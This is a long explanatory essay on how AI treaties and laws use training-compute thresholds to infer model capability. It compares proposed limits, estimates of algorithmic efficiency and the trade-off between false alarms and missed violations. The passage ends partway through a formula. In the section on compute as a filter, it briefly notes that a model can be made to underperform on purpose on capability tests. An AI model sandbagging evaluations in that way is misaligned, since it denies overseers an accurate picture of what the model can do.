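# False alarms and missed violations when AI treaties infer capability from training compute

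## What a compute trigger infers and how it can be wrong

A compute trigger is an amount of computation at which an AI agreement or law singles out the training of a model for attention. Governments may want to limit how capable AI models become, but outsiders can't easily measure what a model can do, and nobody can measure it before the model exists. Training computation is much easier to observe, so several draft treaties and some laws set thresholds for it and treat it as a sign of capability. This can be wrong because some developers get far more capability than others out of the same computation. A trigger low enough to catch a very efficient developer also catches many harmless training runs, and raising it to suit a typical developer lets the efficient one through.

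Suppose an agreement forbids models above a certain capability, and a developer in a rival country accurately declares a training run of 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. (False declarations and hidden data centres are a separate problem.) An inspector sees only this figure, with no access to the code, training data or test results. Does that much computation imply that the model is forbidden?

### From compute to capability

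Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is a total, not a speed, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens it to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations if it runs at full speed for a week. At that rate, the declared run would take 10,000 such chips ten or eleven weeks. It would take longer in practice, since chips never run at full speed throughout.

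Efficiency is how much capability a developer gets per FLOP, as a multiple of what a reference method got at a reference date. A developer with an efficiency of 3 needs a third of the compute the reference method would need for an equally capable model. Better training algorithms, data and model designs all raise efficiency. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by efficiency, which is roughly the compute the reference method would have needed to reach the same result.

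An agreement can set its capability line, the level above which a model breaks the agreement, as an amount of effective compute. This is a simplification because, as Heim and Koessler point out, effective compute only has a value relative to a chosen measure of performance, and researchers have not settled on one. They also advise regulators against using it for now, partly because an outsider would need a developer's proprietary information to calculate it. The problem is worse for a treaty inspector, who sees only the physical compute and has to guess the algorithmic efficiency by which it is multiplied.

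Suppose, using invented numbers, that the capability line is 10^26 effective FLOP and a developer declares a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The line is five times the declared compute, so the run breaks the agreement if and only if the developer is more than five times as efficient as the reference method.

The inspectorate won't know the answer, but it can estimate a range. A quantile is the point in that range below which a stated share of the probability lies. Say analysts think the developer's efficiency is as likely to be above 3 as below it, and put 95% of the probability below 8. Their central estimate, the 50th percentile, is 3. A worst-case bound at the 95th percentile is 8. The trigger, meaning the declared compute at or above which the agreement flags a run, is then the capability line divided by whichever efficiency the parties decide to assume:

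- With the central estimate, the trigger is 10^26 ÷ 3, or about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.
- With the worst-case bound, it is 10^26 ÷ 8, or 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP.

A higher quantile means a lower trigger. The declared run of 2 × 10^25 falls between the two triggers, so the choice of quantile alone determines whether the run is flagged for the inspector. On this estimate, the chance that the run is a violation is between 5% and 50%, and nothing in the declaration can narrow that range.

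An efficiency figure is meaningful only with a rule for which operations count as training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run on general data. Under the recitals of the EU's AI Act, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data also count. The work that follows pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite. If a treaty doesn't count that work, the resulting improvements will look like unexplained gains in efficiency. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the compute it used at usually around 1% of pre-training, but that figure is already out of date. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the European Commission's research centre that is also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, put the share at roughly 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese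 reasoning model.

### Four outcomes

A flag is the automatic result of crossing the trigger, whereas an accusation is a claim by a party or an inspectorate that somebody has broken the agreement. Both a flag and the absence of one can be right or wrong. The run above can produce any of these four outcomes, depending on how efficient the developer actually is and where the parties set the trigger.

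| True efficiency | Effective compute | Trigger at 3.3 × 10^25 (central estimate) | Trigger at 1.25 × 10^25 (worst-case bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 × 10^25, below the line | No flag: correct pass | Flag: false alarm |
| 6 | 1.2 × 10^26, above the line | No flag: missed violation | Flag: correct flag |

This way of sorting decisions comes from signal detection theory. Engineers and mathematicians developed it in the 1940s and early 1950s for radar, where an operator had to judge whether a faint echo was an aircraft or noise, and psychologists soon adopted it to study perception. A radar operator with a poor signal can report more echoes and miss fewer aircraft, but will also raise more false alarms. Only a clearer signal reduces both errors. Similarly, when the inspector moves the trigger, one error becomes less common and the other more common, and only better knowledge of the developer's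 efficiency would reduce both.

### Compute as the rule and compute as evidence

The table assumes that the treaty bans capability. Many proposals ban compute instead, and then the errors look quite different.

If an agreement prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a run of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP violates it, even if the resulting model is useless. If declarations are accurate, the inspector has nothing to infer and can't raise a false alarm about the violation. But a low threshold is over-inclusive, because it also bans models that would have done no harm. A very efficient developer may also build a dangerous model with less than 10^24 FLOP without breaking any rule.

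If the agreement prohibits a capability and treats compute only as evidence of it, a developer who uses a lot of compute so inefficiently that the model lacks that capability has not violated the agreement. Flagging that training run is a false alarm, and accusing the developer based on the flag alone would be unjust.

Bans on compute and bans on capability both involve uncertainty about efficiency, but different people have to deal with it. The drafters of a compute ban deal with it when they pick a number that binds everyone alike. Under a capability ban, an inspector has to judge a particular country's engineers again for each declared run. The compute ban is cruder, but it gives the parties less to argue about. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes this point in defence of its own draft,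 arguing that numerical caps are common in treaties because they prevent disputes over how to read vaguer wording.

The draft by Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research organisation, is a ban on compute, though they say they would rather limit capability. They settle for compute because, before a model is trained, no one can confidently predict what it will be able to do. The draft also addresses training efficiency, which a compute total doesn't show. It restricts research into better training methods, and it confines training runs above a monitored size to techniques on an approved list, with the training code open to inspectors. An inspector with that access has much less to guess about efficiency than one who sees only the total.

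The draft still relies on inference, because its definitions count unauthorised AI development that violates the training limits as an attempt to create superintelligence, meaning AI capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction. A developer who carelessly exceeded the limit while training a mediocre model would have violated the compute rule, but could easily have had no such aim. The draft's technical body may authorise larger runs for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, but this only helps developers who ask beforehand.

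The EU's AI Act, a law rather than a treaty, falls between the two designs. Its legal test is whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. According to Heim and Koessler, the provider may then try to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. The threshold therefore determines who has the burden of proof but doesn't settle the final classification. To catch models that the threshold misses, the Commission can also classify a model below it on other grounds, such as its number of users.

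### The numbers in proposals and laws

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four deal mainly with verification methods and don't specify a compute limit. The other four would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute, but their limits differ by a factor of up to 1,000. Scher and colleagues set the lowest, at 10^24 FLOP. The "pause button" proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues in 2025 sets it at 10^25. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, both set it at 10^27 and would require a licence from 10^25 upwards.

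| Text | Level (FLOP) | Effect of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, draft agreement | 10^24 | Prohibition |
| | 10^23, for further training of an existing model | Prohibition |
| | 10^22 | Prior report, approval and monitoring |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Prohibition |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 | Prohibition |
| | 10^25 | Licence |
| EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | 10^25 | Rebuttable presumption; duties to notify, evaluate and reduce risks |
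| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, since revoked) | 10^26 | Report to the government |
| | 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report to the government |
| California Senate Bill 1047 (2024, vetoed) | 10^26 | Would have brought the model within the bill |

The highest threshold for prohibiting a training run is a thousand times the lowest. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in rented chips. At that rate, a run at the lowest threshold would cost about $700,000 and a run at the highest about $700 million.

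The limit of 10^24 FLOP proposed by Scher and colleagues is the only treaty limit clearly documented as deliberately cautious. They argue that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model, and that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. So they set it slightly below the scale of models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and describe the gap as breathing room and a buffer against more efficient training. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit by mid-2025. Many of those can be freely downloaded and nobody can recall them, so the draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that predate the agreement.

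The 10^22 FLOP threshold is meant to bring training runs to the inspectors' attention without catching hobbyists by accident. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would need around a week to reach it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the same text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains the same three numbers and describes its quantities as best guesses. The two versions differ in the approval they require for runs at the 10^22 level. In the website version, thirty days of silence from the international authority counts as approval unless it asks for more time. In the 2025 paper, American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility must both approve in writing before training starts, which gives each country a veto over the other's runs.

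Koopmanschap and Barten list the other three proposals' limits without the reasoning behind them, and a reader can't tell from a number alone how cautious a limit was meant to be. The proposers of a 10^27 limit might have been confident that smaller models are safe, or they might have guessed that governments would accept that number.

The legal thresholds had other aims. Erben and colleagues think the EU's threshold of 10^25 was probably meant to catch models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time of drafting. Heim and Koessler, writing in July 2024, read the American order's threshold of 10^26, which was higher than any officially reported training run at the time, as an attempt to catch the next generation of models. In their scheme, a threshold between 10^24 and 10^25 would have been "a very cautious approach", with the widest margin of safety and the greatest risk of over-inclusion.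 The draft agreement's threshold of 10^24 is at the bottom of that range, and the frontier has moved up since.

By 2025 Erben and colleagues judged that the European threshold of 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and recommended 10^26. (Their study does not represent the Commission's position.) Their reasoning was largely about the regulator's capacity. They want it to concentrate on the ten or twenty most advanced models, and they advise against using compute to track a fixed level of capability over time. That is sensible for an office with a limited staff, but it doesn't transfer well to a treaty that forbids a fixed level of capability, because a dangerous model remains dangerous after twenty others have overtaken it.

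### Why compute makes a better filter than a verdict

Heim and Koessler argue for using compute thresholds only as an "initial filter." In their view, a model that crosses the threshold should come under oversight and closer study, and the results of that study should determine what the developer has to do.

Compute suits that first step because it is easy to calculate and a developer can estimate it before training starts. An outside party, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check it without learning trade secrets. Capability tests, by contrast, require a trained or partly trained model and extensive expert work, and a developer who wants to look harmless can make the model underperform on purpose.

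Training compute is weak as a final verdict on a model's risk because the inference from compute to risk takes several uncertain steps. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, which measures its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, whose early versions scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Specialised models may not follow this pattern at all. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took very little compute to train compared with a large language model. The American order set a separate, much lower threshold for models trained on biological data because of concern about biology.

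Heim and Koessler conclude from this that a crude measure should trigger only light, reversible consequences, and that heavy or irreversible ones should wait for a better measure. They allow precautionary measures based on compute alone, provided the developer can have them lifted once closer study shows the model is harmless. Regulators in other fields work in a similar way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, carries out a full ecological risk assessment only after finding that a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reaches the same conclusion as Heim and Koessler, and so in effect do Erben and colleagues, but these are not independent opinions, because Heim is an author of both the 2024 paper and the 2025 study.

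Scher and colleagues raise the serious objection that a filter followed by a test only works if the model can safely exist long enough to be tested. They believe that it can't, at least for the systems they fear most, and that the world has to stop before anyone trains such a model. On that view, only a hard limit on compute acts in time, and acting early means accepting that the limit will also block some harmless models.

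The objection is a strong argument for banning large runs outright, but a much weaker one for treating compute as proof of a violation under a ban on capability. Even a government that accepts every premise of Scher and colleagues would be wrong to announce that a rival has built a forbidden model when it knows only that the rival used 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The premises might justify asking the rival to halt the run while inspectors investigate, since a halt is much easier to reverse than an accusation or the sanctions that follow from one.

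Heim and Koessler wrote about domestic regulation, where the second step is fairly easy to arrange because a regulator can order a company to hand over test results. A state can refuse such an order, but the draft agreement shows that a treaty could still include a second step. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, its technical body may demand copies of the model at intermediate stages of training and suspend the run if they show worrying abilities. Parties that won't grant one another such access have only the declared compute and an estimate of efficiency, so how often they make false accusations or miss violations depends on how good that estimate is.

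## Estimating how efficiently a rival trains its models

An inspector can work out a range for a rival's efficiency from published research. The calculation starts from a reference method and a reference date. A good reference is a training recipe whose compute and results are both public. Its efficiency on the reference date is 1 by definition, and the inspector multiplies that by three factors:

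efficiency = g^t × d × p

The factor g is the whole field's yearly gain in efficiency, and t is the number of years since the reference date. The factor d is this developer's efficiency relative to the field's, which is below 1 if it lags, and p covers any gains from post-training that the other factors leave out. Because the factors multiply, it is easier to add their base-10 logarithms. A factor of 10 then counts as 1, a factor of 3 as about 0.5 and a factor of 2 as about 0.3.

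### How fast the field improves

The most commonly quoted estimate of the yearly gain is 3×, meaning that each year a developer needs a third of the compute to reach the same capability. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), a statistical study of models released between 2012 and 2023. The study covers only pre-training and ends before developers began training models to reason at length, so it is a better guide to past progress than to the current rate. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64× for the yearly gain, recalculated on newer data.

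Even that interval may be too narrow, because the 2024 study assumes that all developers at a given date have equally good methods. The study understates progress if developers with better methods also tend to use more compute, and overstates progress if they tend to use less. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this correlation could bias such estimates by up to about a factor of ten.

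Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a different approach and estimated that training efficiency improves about 6× a year. They combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, to place 179 models on one scale of capability. To separate the effect of compute from that of better training methods, they estimated how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same, using four models of different sizes from each of three generations of Meta's Llama. They attributed the remaining progress, 0.297 points of capability a year, to better methods. In the Llama estimate, capability rose 0.168 points per unit of log compute, so the yearly efficiency gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

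That result depends almost entirely on the slope. The first two Llama generations give 5× and 4× a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and Ho and colleagues don't know why. Their full range is from 1×, or no progress, to 50×.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used time horizons instead of benchmarks. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR, a US research organisation, publishes these figures for models going back to 2019. Whitfill and colleagues calculated how fast effective compute must have grown to produce the trend in time horizons, then subtracted the growth in actual compute. They attributed the rest, about 3.5× a year (95% interval roughly 2× to 37×), to better methods. Unlike the 2024 study's estimate, theirs includes gains from post-training.

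The estimated efficiency gain is very sensitive to how fast the time horizon grows. Whitfill and colleagues describe a time horizon that doubles every seven months, but Ho and colleagues cite METR evidence that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024. Whitfill and colleagues also report that the time horizon rises by 0.454% for each 1% of extra compute. If that slope holds and compute grows 4.1× a year, a seven-month doubling time implies an efficiency gain of about 3.3× a year, and a four-month doubling time implies about 24×.

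The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by Scher (2025), who led the writing of the draft agreement with the 10^24 limit. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks, then traced how the least compute used to reach each level of the index fell over time. The median fall across levels was 16× a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement of the data was about 60×. Individual levels ranged from 2× to roughly 30,000×. After taking other research into account, Scher settled on 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

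A critic in the post's comments took that spread as a sign that the method is unreliable. The method picks out record holders, so a model can set the trend if analysts have underestimated its compute. The critic also thought that developers of recent models had put more effort into training for the benchmarks. Yet he agreed that 3× was too low for this kind of progress. Scher forecast that the compute needed to match a leading Chinese model would fall twentyfold in a year, and the critic forecast about thirteenfold.

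The Epoch essay, whose author worked on some of these estimates, gives a guess of 10× a year once all training compute is included, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. It says the guess might change from one day to the next.

| Estimate | Basis | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Statistical model of pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) |
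| Whitfill and colleagues | Growth in time horizons, less growth in compute | 3.5× | 2–37× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmarks, with a slope from Llama models | 6× | 1–50× (range across model families) |
| Epoch AI | The author's judgement, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |
| Scher | Least compute to reach a given score, plus judgement | 20× | 2–200× (80%) |

These five estimates are not independent. Several use Epoch's compute estimates, and both Whitfill and colleagues and Ho and colleagues take a slope from Llama 3.1. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* and the paper by Ho and colleagues also share a lead author, whose view is counted again in the Epoch guess. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, lists two more figures close to 3×: a guess of about 4× by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of 3× from prices. But those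 prices are for running models, which can become cheaper without any change in the cost of training.

### Why the rate depends on the starting point

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, questioned whether a single yearly rate exists. They trained small language models with older and newer methods and compared how much compute each needed. Most of the improvements they tested reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7. An inspector who multiplies the published gains for a rival's known techniques will therefore overestimate the rival's efficiency.

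The big exception was the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Many language models before 2017 were LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads text one word at a time. The efficiency advantage of Transformers grew with scale, from 7.9× at a modest level of performance to 29× at a better one. Extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, it was more than 300×. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this switch and a later correction to the balance between model size and data account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

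If efficiency gains grow with scale, the measured rate of improvement depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The series improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at 2×. An inspector who applied the 63% rate to a rival whose compute had stayed level would credit the rival with gains it never made. The reference method should therefore be recent and tested at a scale close to that of the runs the treaty covers.

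The experiments were small, with models of at most 29 million parameters, and the large multiples come from extending the trend across several powers of ten. The experiments also leave out improvements in training data, which produced most of the recent gains, according to the Epoch essay. If so, an inspector would have trouble detecting much of a rival's progress. Researchers publish new architectures, but a developer can filter its data better or commission better training examples without outsiders noticing.

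### Catching up or moving ahead

Scher separates two kinds of progress, which explains part of the gap between 3× and 20×. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match what an existing model can do. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most advanced models. Catching up can be faster because a developer can train on the output of existing models and knows that the goal is achievable.

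Enforcing a treaty's capability limit requires an estimate of how little compute it would take to cross that limit. If today's models have already reached it, as they would have under a treaty that tries to roll capabilities back, a violator only has to catch up. Copying an existing model reduces the compute needed to match it but, as the Epoch essay points out, doesn't give a developer access to higher capabilities. The slower frontier rate is therefore the better guide if the limit is well above anything that exists.

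Even where the catch-up figures apply, they track only the most efficient model at each capability level. That makes them useful for a worst-case bound, because a developer that efficient could violate a treaty unnoticed. They are too high as a central estimate for an ordinary developer, and an inspector who starts from them and then adds an allowance for differences between developers counts the leaders' advantage twice.

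### How much developers differ

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, have the best evidence on these differences. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and estimated how scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, depended on compute, release date and developer. Over that period, progress shared by the whole field raised compute efficiency 7.5-fold. The range across developers was larger. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got 60.5 times as much.

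Efficiency also varied among models from the same developer. After allowing for compute and date, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, and 186 times as efficient on a test of difficult mathematics. So knowing who trained a model still leaves much of its efficiency unexplained.

If the differences in efficiency follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 41× gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.63 orders of magnitude. That is probably wider than the spread among the models a treaty would cover, because many of the 809 models are small or specialised. For the large proprietary models, Mertens and colleagues relied on outsiders' rough estimates of compute, and any error in those estimates would appear as a difference in efficiency. They also found that compute accounts for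 80–90% of performance at the frontier, where a treaty would most likely apply.

Still, their regression results show how easily an inspector could misjudge a particular rival. Across all 809 models, Meta appears about twice as efficient as DeepSeek. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, DeepSeek appears about seven times as efficient as Meta by the same calculation. An inspector who used the first comparison to judge DeepSeek's large training runs would have underestimated its efficiency relative to Meta's by more than a factor of ten.

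### Models that compute ranks wrongly

Compute predicts capability well when the training method stays the same. Whitfill and colleagues found that within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, a single straight line relating log compute to log time horizon explained about 90% of the variation. Errors appear when an inspector uses compute to compare models from different families or years.

OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the scale built by Ho and colleagues and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a difference equal to about a year of progress at the frontier. Yet GPT-5's final training run used less compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. A compute threshold set between the two runs would have flagged GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. Epoch attributes the lower compute to OpenAI's decision to concentrate on post-training. It also thinks that developing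 GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, so a treaty that counted only the final run would have missed much of the effort.

In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model from Anthropic. xAI's Grok 4 was also less capable than its training compute would suggest. About a month after its release, OpenAI matched it with GPT-5, which used roughly a fifth of the compute by Epoch's estimate.

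Errors in the other direction matter more to a government worried about missed violations. Two Chinese models from 2025 are among the best documented:

- Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its own Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, on about a tenth of the compute. Scher calculated the newer model's compute at about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The draft agreement's limit of 10^24 would have permitted it while prohibiting the weaker model.
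- DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on Scher's index in September 2025, with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. No model in his main dataset reached 65 with less compute. It was well below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Compute still ranks models fairly well across a range as wide as the one in Mertens and colleagues' data, where models at the 95th percentile of compute used more than 1,300 times as much as those at the 5th. But treaty decisions concern runs near the trigger, where a five- or tenfold difference in efficiency can reverse the ranking.

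### What the declared figure leaves out

Reasoning training is one reason newer models get so much from their compute. A developer gives a model problems with checkable answers and rewards successful attempts, which teaches it to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 was an early product of this approach. Epoch AI, writing with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, believes that OpenAI built it from the earlier GPT-4o with less than 10% extra compute. o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48%. DeepSeek used about a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute on reasoning training for R1-Zero, and its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%.

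In both cases capability jumped, but the declared compute total would hardly have changed. The gap may narrow as developers use more compute at this stage, since the increase will show up in the declaration. Epoch reported in 2025 that reasoning compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher" model, so much of the relevant compute may be someone else's. DistilBERT, which predates the current generation of language models, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Under the usual rules, an accurate declaration covers the student's training but not the teacher's. If the teacher is a foreign model that anyone can download, the inspector may know exactly how much compute went into it but have no way to tell that the rival used it.

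Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, raises the same problem. Microsoft used GPT-4o to help write the training data for its phi-4 model, and generating that text took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training. Some developers now use models to design entire training exercises or to grade answers during reasoning training. Most counting rules leave out the compute used to build those graders.

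Inference compute is the computation a model uses to answer questions after training. A reasoning model does better when it can use more of it, and better still with tools such as a web browser or a way to run code. Training compute includes neither. For reasoning models, Scher used the published scores from their highest effort setting, which makes them look more efficient to train than they would at a lower setting. A treaty that defines its capability line by test results therefore has to specify how much computation and which tools a model may use in the test, because the same model could fall on either side of the line depending on those conditions.

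### Combining the factors

Suppose the reference method is a well-documented reasoning model from six months ago. (This illustration takes some of its numbers from the research above and assumes the rest.) For the yearly efficiency gain, the inspector uses Epoch's guess of 10×, with its 80% interval of 2× to 50×. In powers of ten, the median is 1 and the interval implies a standard deviation of 0.55. Both halve over six months, so the field's progress since the reference date has a median of 0.5 powers of ten, or 3.2×, and a standard deviation of 0.27.

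The inspector assumes that efficiency varies between developers with a standard deviation of 0.3, which puts about two-thirds of them within a factor of two of the typical developer. This value is a judgement. It is about half the spread implied by Mertens and colleagues' figure of 41×, because serious attempts at a frontier model should vary less than a collection of 809 models of every size.

Post-training needs no separate adjustment in this case, because the 10× already includes it and the reference model has had reasoning training. An older reference model without that training could need a large adjustment. The Epoch essay cites an estimate that early reasoning models needed only about a tenth of the compute for the same results on science and mathematics benchmarks, so the inspector would have to multiply the efficiency estimate by another ten. An inspector who started from the 3×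 yearly rate for pre-training would also have to add post-training separately. The essay's only yearly figure for post-training is 3×, which Anthropic gave informally and without explanation. Multiplying the two rates gives 9× a year, which is close to Epoch's guess, but the inputs are too weak for the agreement to be much evidence that the guess is right.

| Factor | Median | Standard deviation (powers of ten) |
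|---|---|---|
| Six months of progress in the field | 3.2× | 0.27 |
| This developer's lead or lag | 1× | 0.30 |
| Post-training | already included | already included |
| Efficiency | 3.2× | 0.41 |

The medians multiply, and if the two errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations, which is 0.41. The inspector therefore estimates that the rival is about 3 times as efficient as the reference, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 0.7 and 15. A worst-case bound at the 95th percentile would be 15, and the trigger would be set using that figure. The invented example in the previous section used a median of 3 and a bound of 8, so it overstated how much an inspector can know.

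The upper end is also sensitive to the inspector's assumptions. If the inspector had used the full 0.63 implied by Mertens and colleagues, the median would have stayed at 3.2×, but the 95th percentile would have risen from 15× to about 43×. Data from past models can't show which value is right, because few of those models were large runs with a reliable compute figure. Accurate declarations would gradually add such data, provided the parties also shared some test results.

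The estimate quickly becomes less reliable as the reference method ages. If the method were two years old, the same yearly gain would give a median of 100×, and the uncertainty in that gain alone would push the 95th percentile above 6,000×. Using a six-month-old method avoids most of this problem, but progress could still jump suddenly in that time. Gundlach and colleagues found that progress came mostly from a few changes, so a given half-year may contain almost no improvement or far more than the average.

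### Errors that all developers share

The two uncertainties in the table have different effects across many developers. A mistake about one company's engineers affects only the estimates for that company's runs. Across companies these mistakes are random, since some developers are more efficient than the inspector assumed and others less. But the inspector uses the same yearly gain for every developer, so a mistake in it shifts all the estimates in the same direction. For example, in the slope that Ho and colleagues took from the Llama models, using Llama 3.1 alone in place of Llama 2 changes the yearly gain from 4× to 20×, which makes every developer look more efficient.

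If the inspector assumes that training efficiency grows 10× a year but it actually grows 50×, then after six months developers are on average 2.2 times as efficient as the inspector thinks. Runs that appear safely below the capability line may then be above it in several countries. If efficiency grows only 2× a year, the inspector overestimates it by an average factor of 2.2 after six months, and the trigger will flag harmless runs everywhere.

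Shared error makes such outcomes much more common than they would be if errors were independent. Suppose the inspector judges ten developers and uses the median estimate for each. With independent errors, the chance of underestimating all ten would be 1 in 1,024. With the two standard deviations from the table, it is about 1 in 13, and the chance of overestimating all ten is the same. The estimate for any single developer is equally uncertain in both cases.

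The flags are therefore not independent evidence. If inspectors have overestimated the yearly gain, most or all of ten flags could be false alarms with that single cause. This dependence also means that access to a few models can help inspectors judge the rest. If they examine three flagged runs from unrelated developers and find all three far below the line, they have good reason to doubt the other seven flags.

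An error in estimating one developer's efficiency is random across all the developers a treaty covers, but it may recur every time that developer trains a model. If a company is consistently less efficient than the inspector believes, the trigger will keep flagging its harmless runs, and its government will see a pattern in what the inspectorate considers ordinary variation.

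## From quantile to threshold to error rates

Once an inspector has a median and a spread for a rival's efficiency, one line of algebra turns them into a trigger. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, a run's effective compute is its log training compute plus its log-efficiency. Let E be the capability line on that scale, m the median log-efficiency and s its standard deviation, and assume that log-efficiency follows a bell curve. A run with log compute C crosses the line if its log-efficiency is above E − C. The inspector picks a quantile q and looks for the value of C at which the chance of that is exactly 1 − q. The answer is:

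log10(trigger) = E − m − z(q) × s

Here z(q) is the number of standard deviations that quantile q lies above the median of a bell curve. It is 0 for the 50th percentile, 0.84 for the 80th, 1.64 for the 95th and 2.33 for the 99th. Because z is 0 at the median, a trigger based on the median estimate ignores the spread.

A run declared exactly at a 95th-percentile trigger has a 5% chance of being a violation. The 95% is the share of possible efficiencies that the trigger guards against, not the probability that a flagged developer crossed the line.

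The formula also works in reverse, so it can be used to judge a trigger in someone else's draft. If the capability line is 10^26 effective FLOP, the trigger is 10^25 and the median efficiency is 1, the trigger is one power of ten below the line. That gap is two standard deviations, or roughly the 98th percentile, if the spread s is 0.5, and one standard deviation, or the 84th percentile, if s is 1. Two governments that disagree about the spread will therefore disagree about how cautious the same trigger is.

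### One example in full

Take a treaty with a capability line of 10^26 effective FLOP, so E = 26. The other numbers are also invented, but they are close to the estimates that published research supports:

- The median efficiency is 1 (m = 0), which means that the reference method is whatever a typical developer uses today. An inspector with an older reference method and a median of 3.2 would have to divide every trigger below by 3.2.
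- The spread is s = 0.5, slightly wider than the 0.41 worked out above for a six-month-old reference. It puts 90% of efficiencies between 0.15 and 6.6.
- Declared runs centre on 10^25 FLOP with a standard deviation of 0.5, so about two-thirds of them are between 3.2 × 10^24 and 3.2 × 10^25.
- Large runs are no more or less efficient than small ones.

Under these assumptions, log effective compute is the sum of two independent variables that each follow a bell curve, so it also follows a bell curve, with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71. The capability line is 1 above the mean, or 1.41 standard deviations, so the base rate, the share of violations among all declared runs, is 7.9%.

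For the 95th percentile, the trigger is 26 − 0 − 1.645 × 0.5 = 25.18 on the log scale, or 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. On that scale, the trigger is 0.18 above the centre of the declared runs, about a third of a standard deviation, and 36% of runs are at least that large.

The inspector also needs the share of runs that are both above the trigger and above the capability line. At each amount of compute above the trigger, the inspector multiplies the share of runs of that size by the chance that such a run crosses the line, then adds up the results:

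P(flag and violation) = ∫ f(C) × Φ((C − E + m) / s) dC, for all C above the trigger

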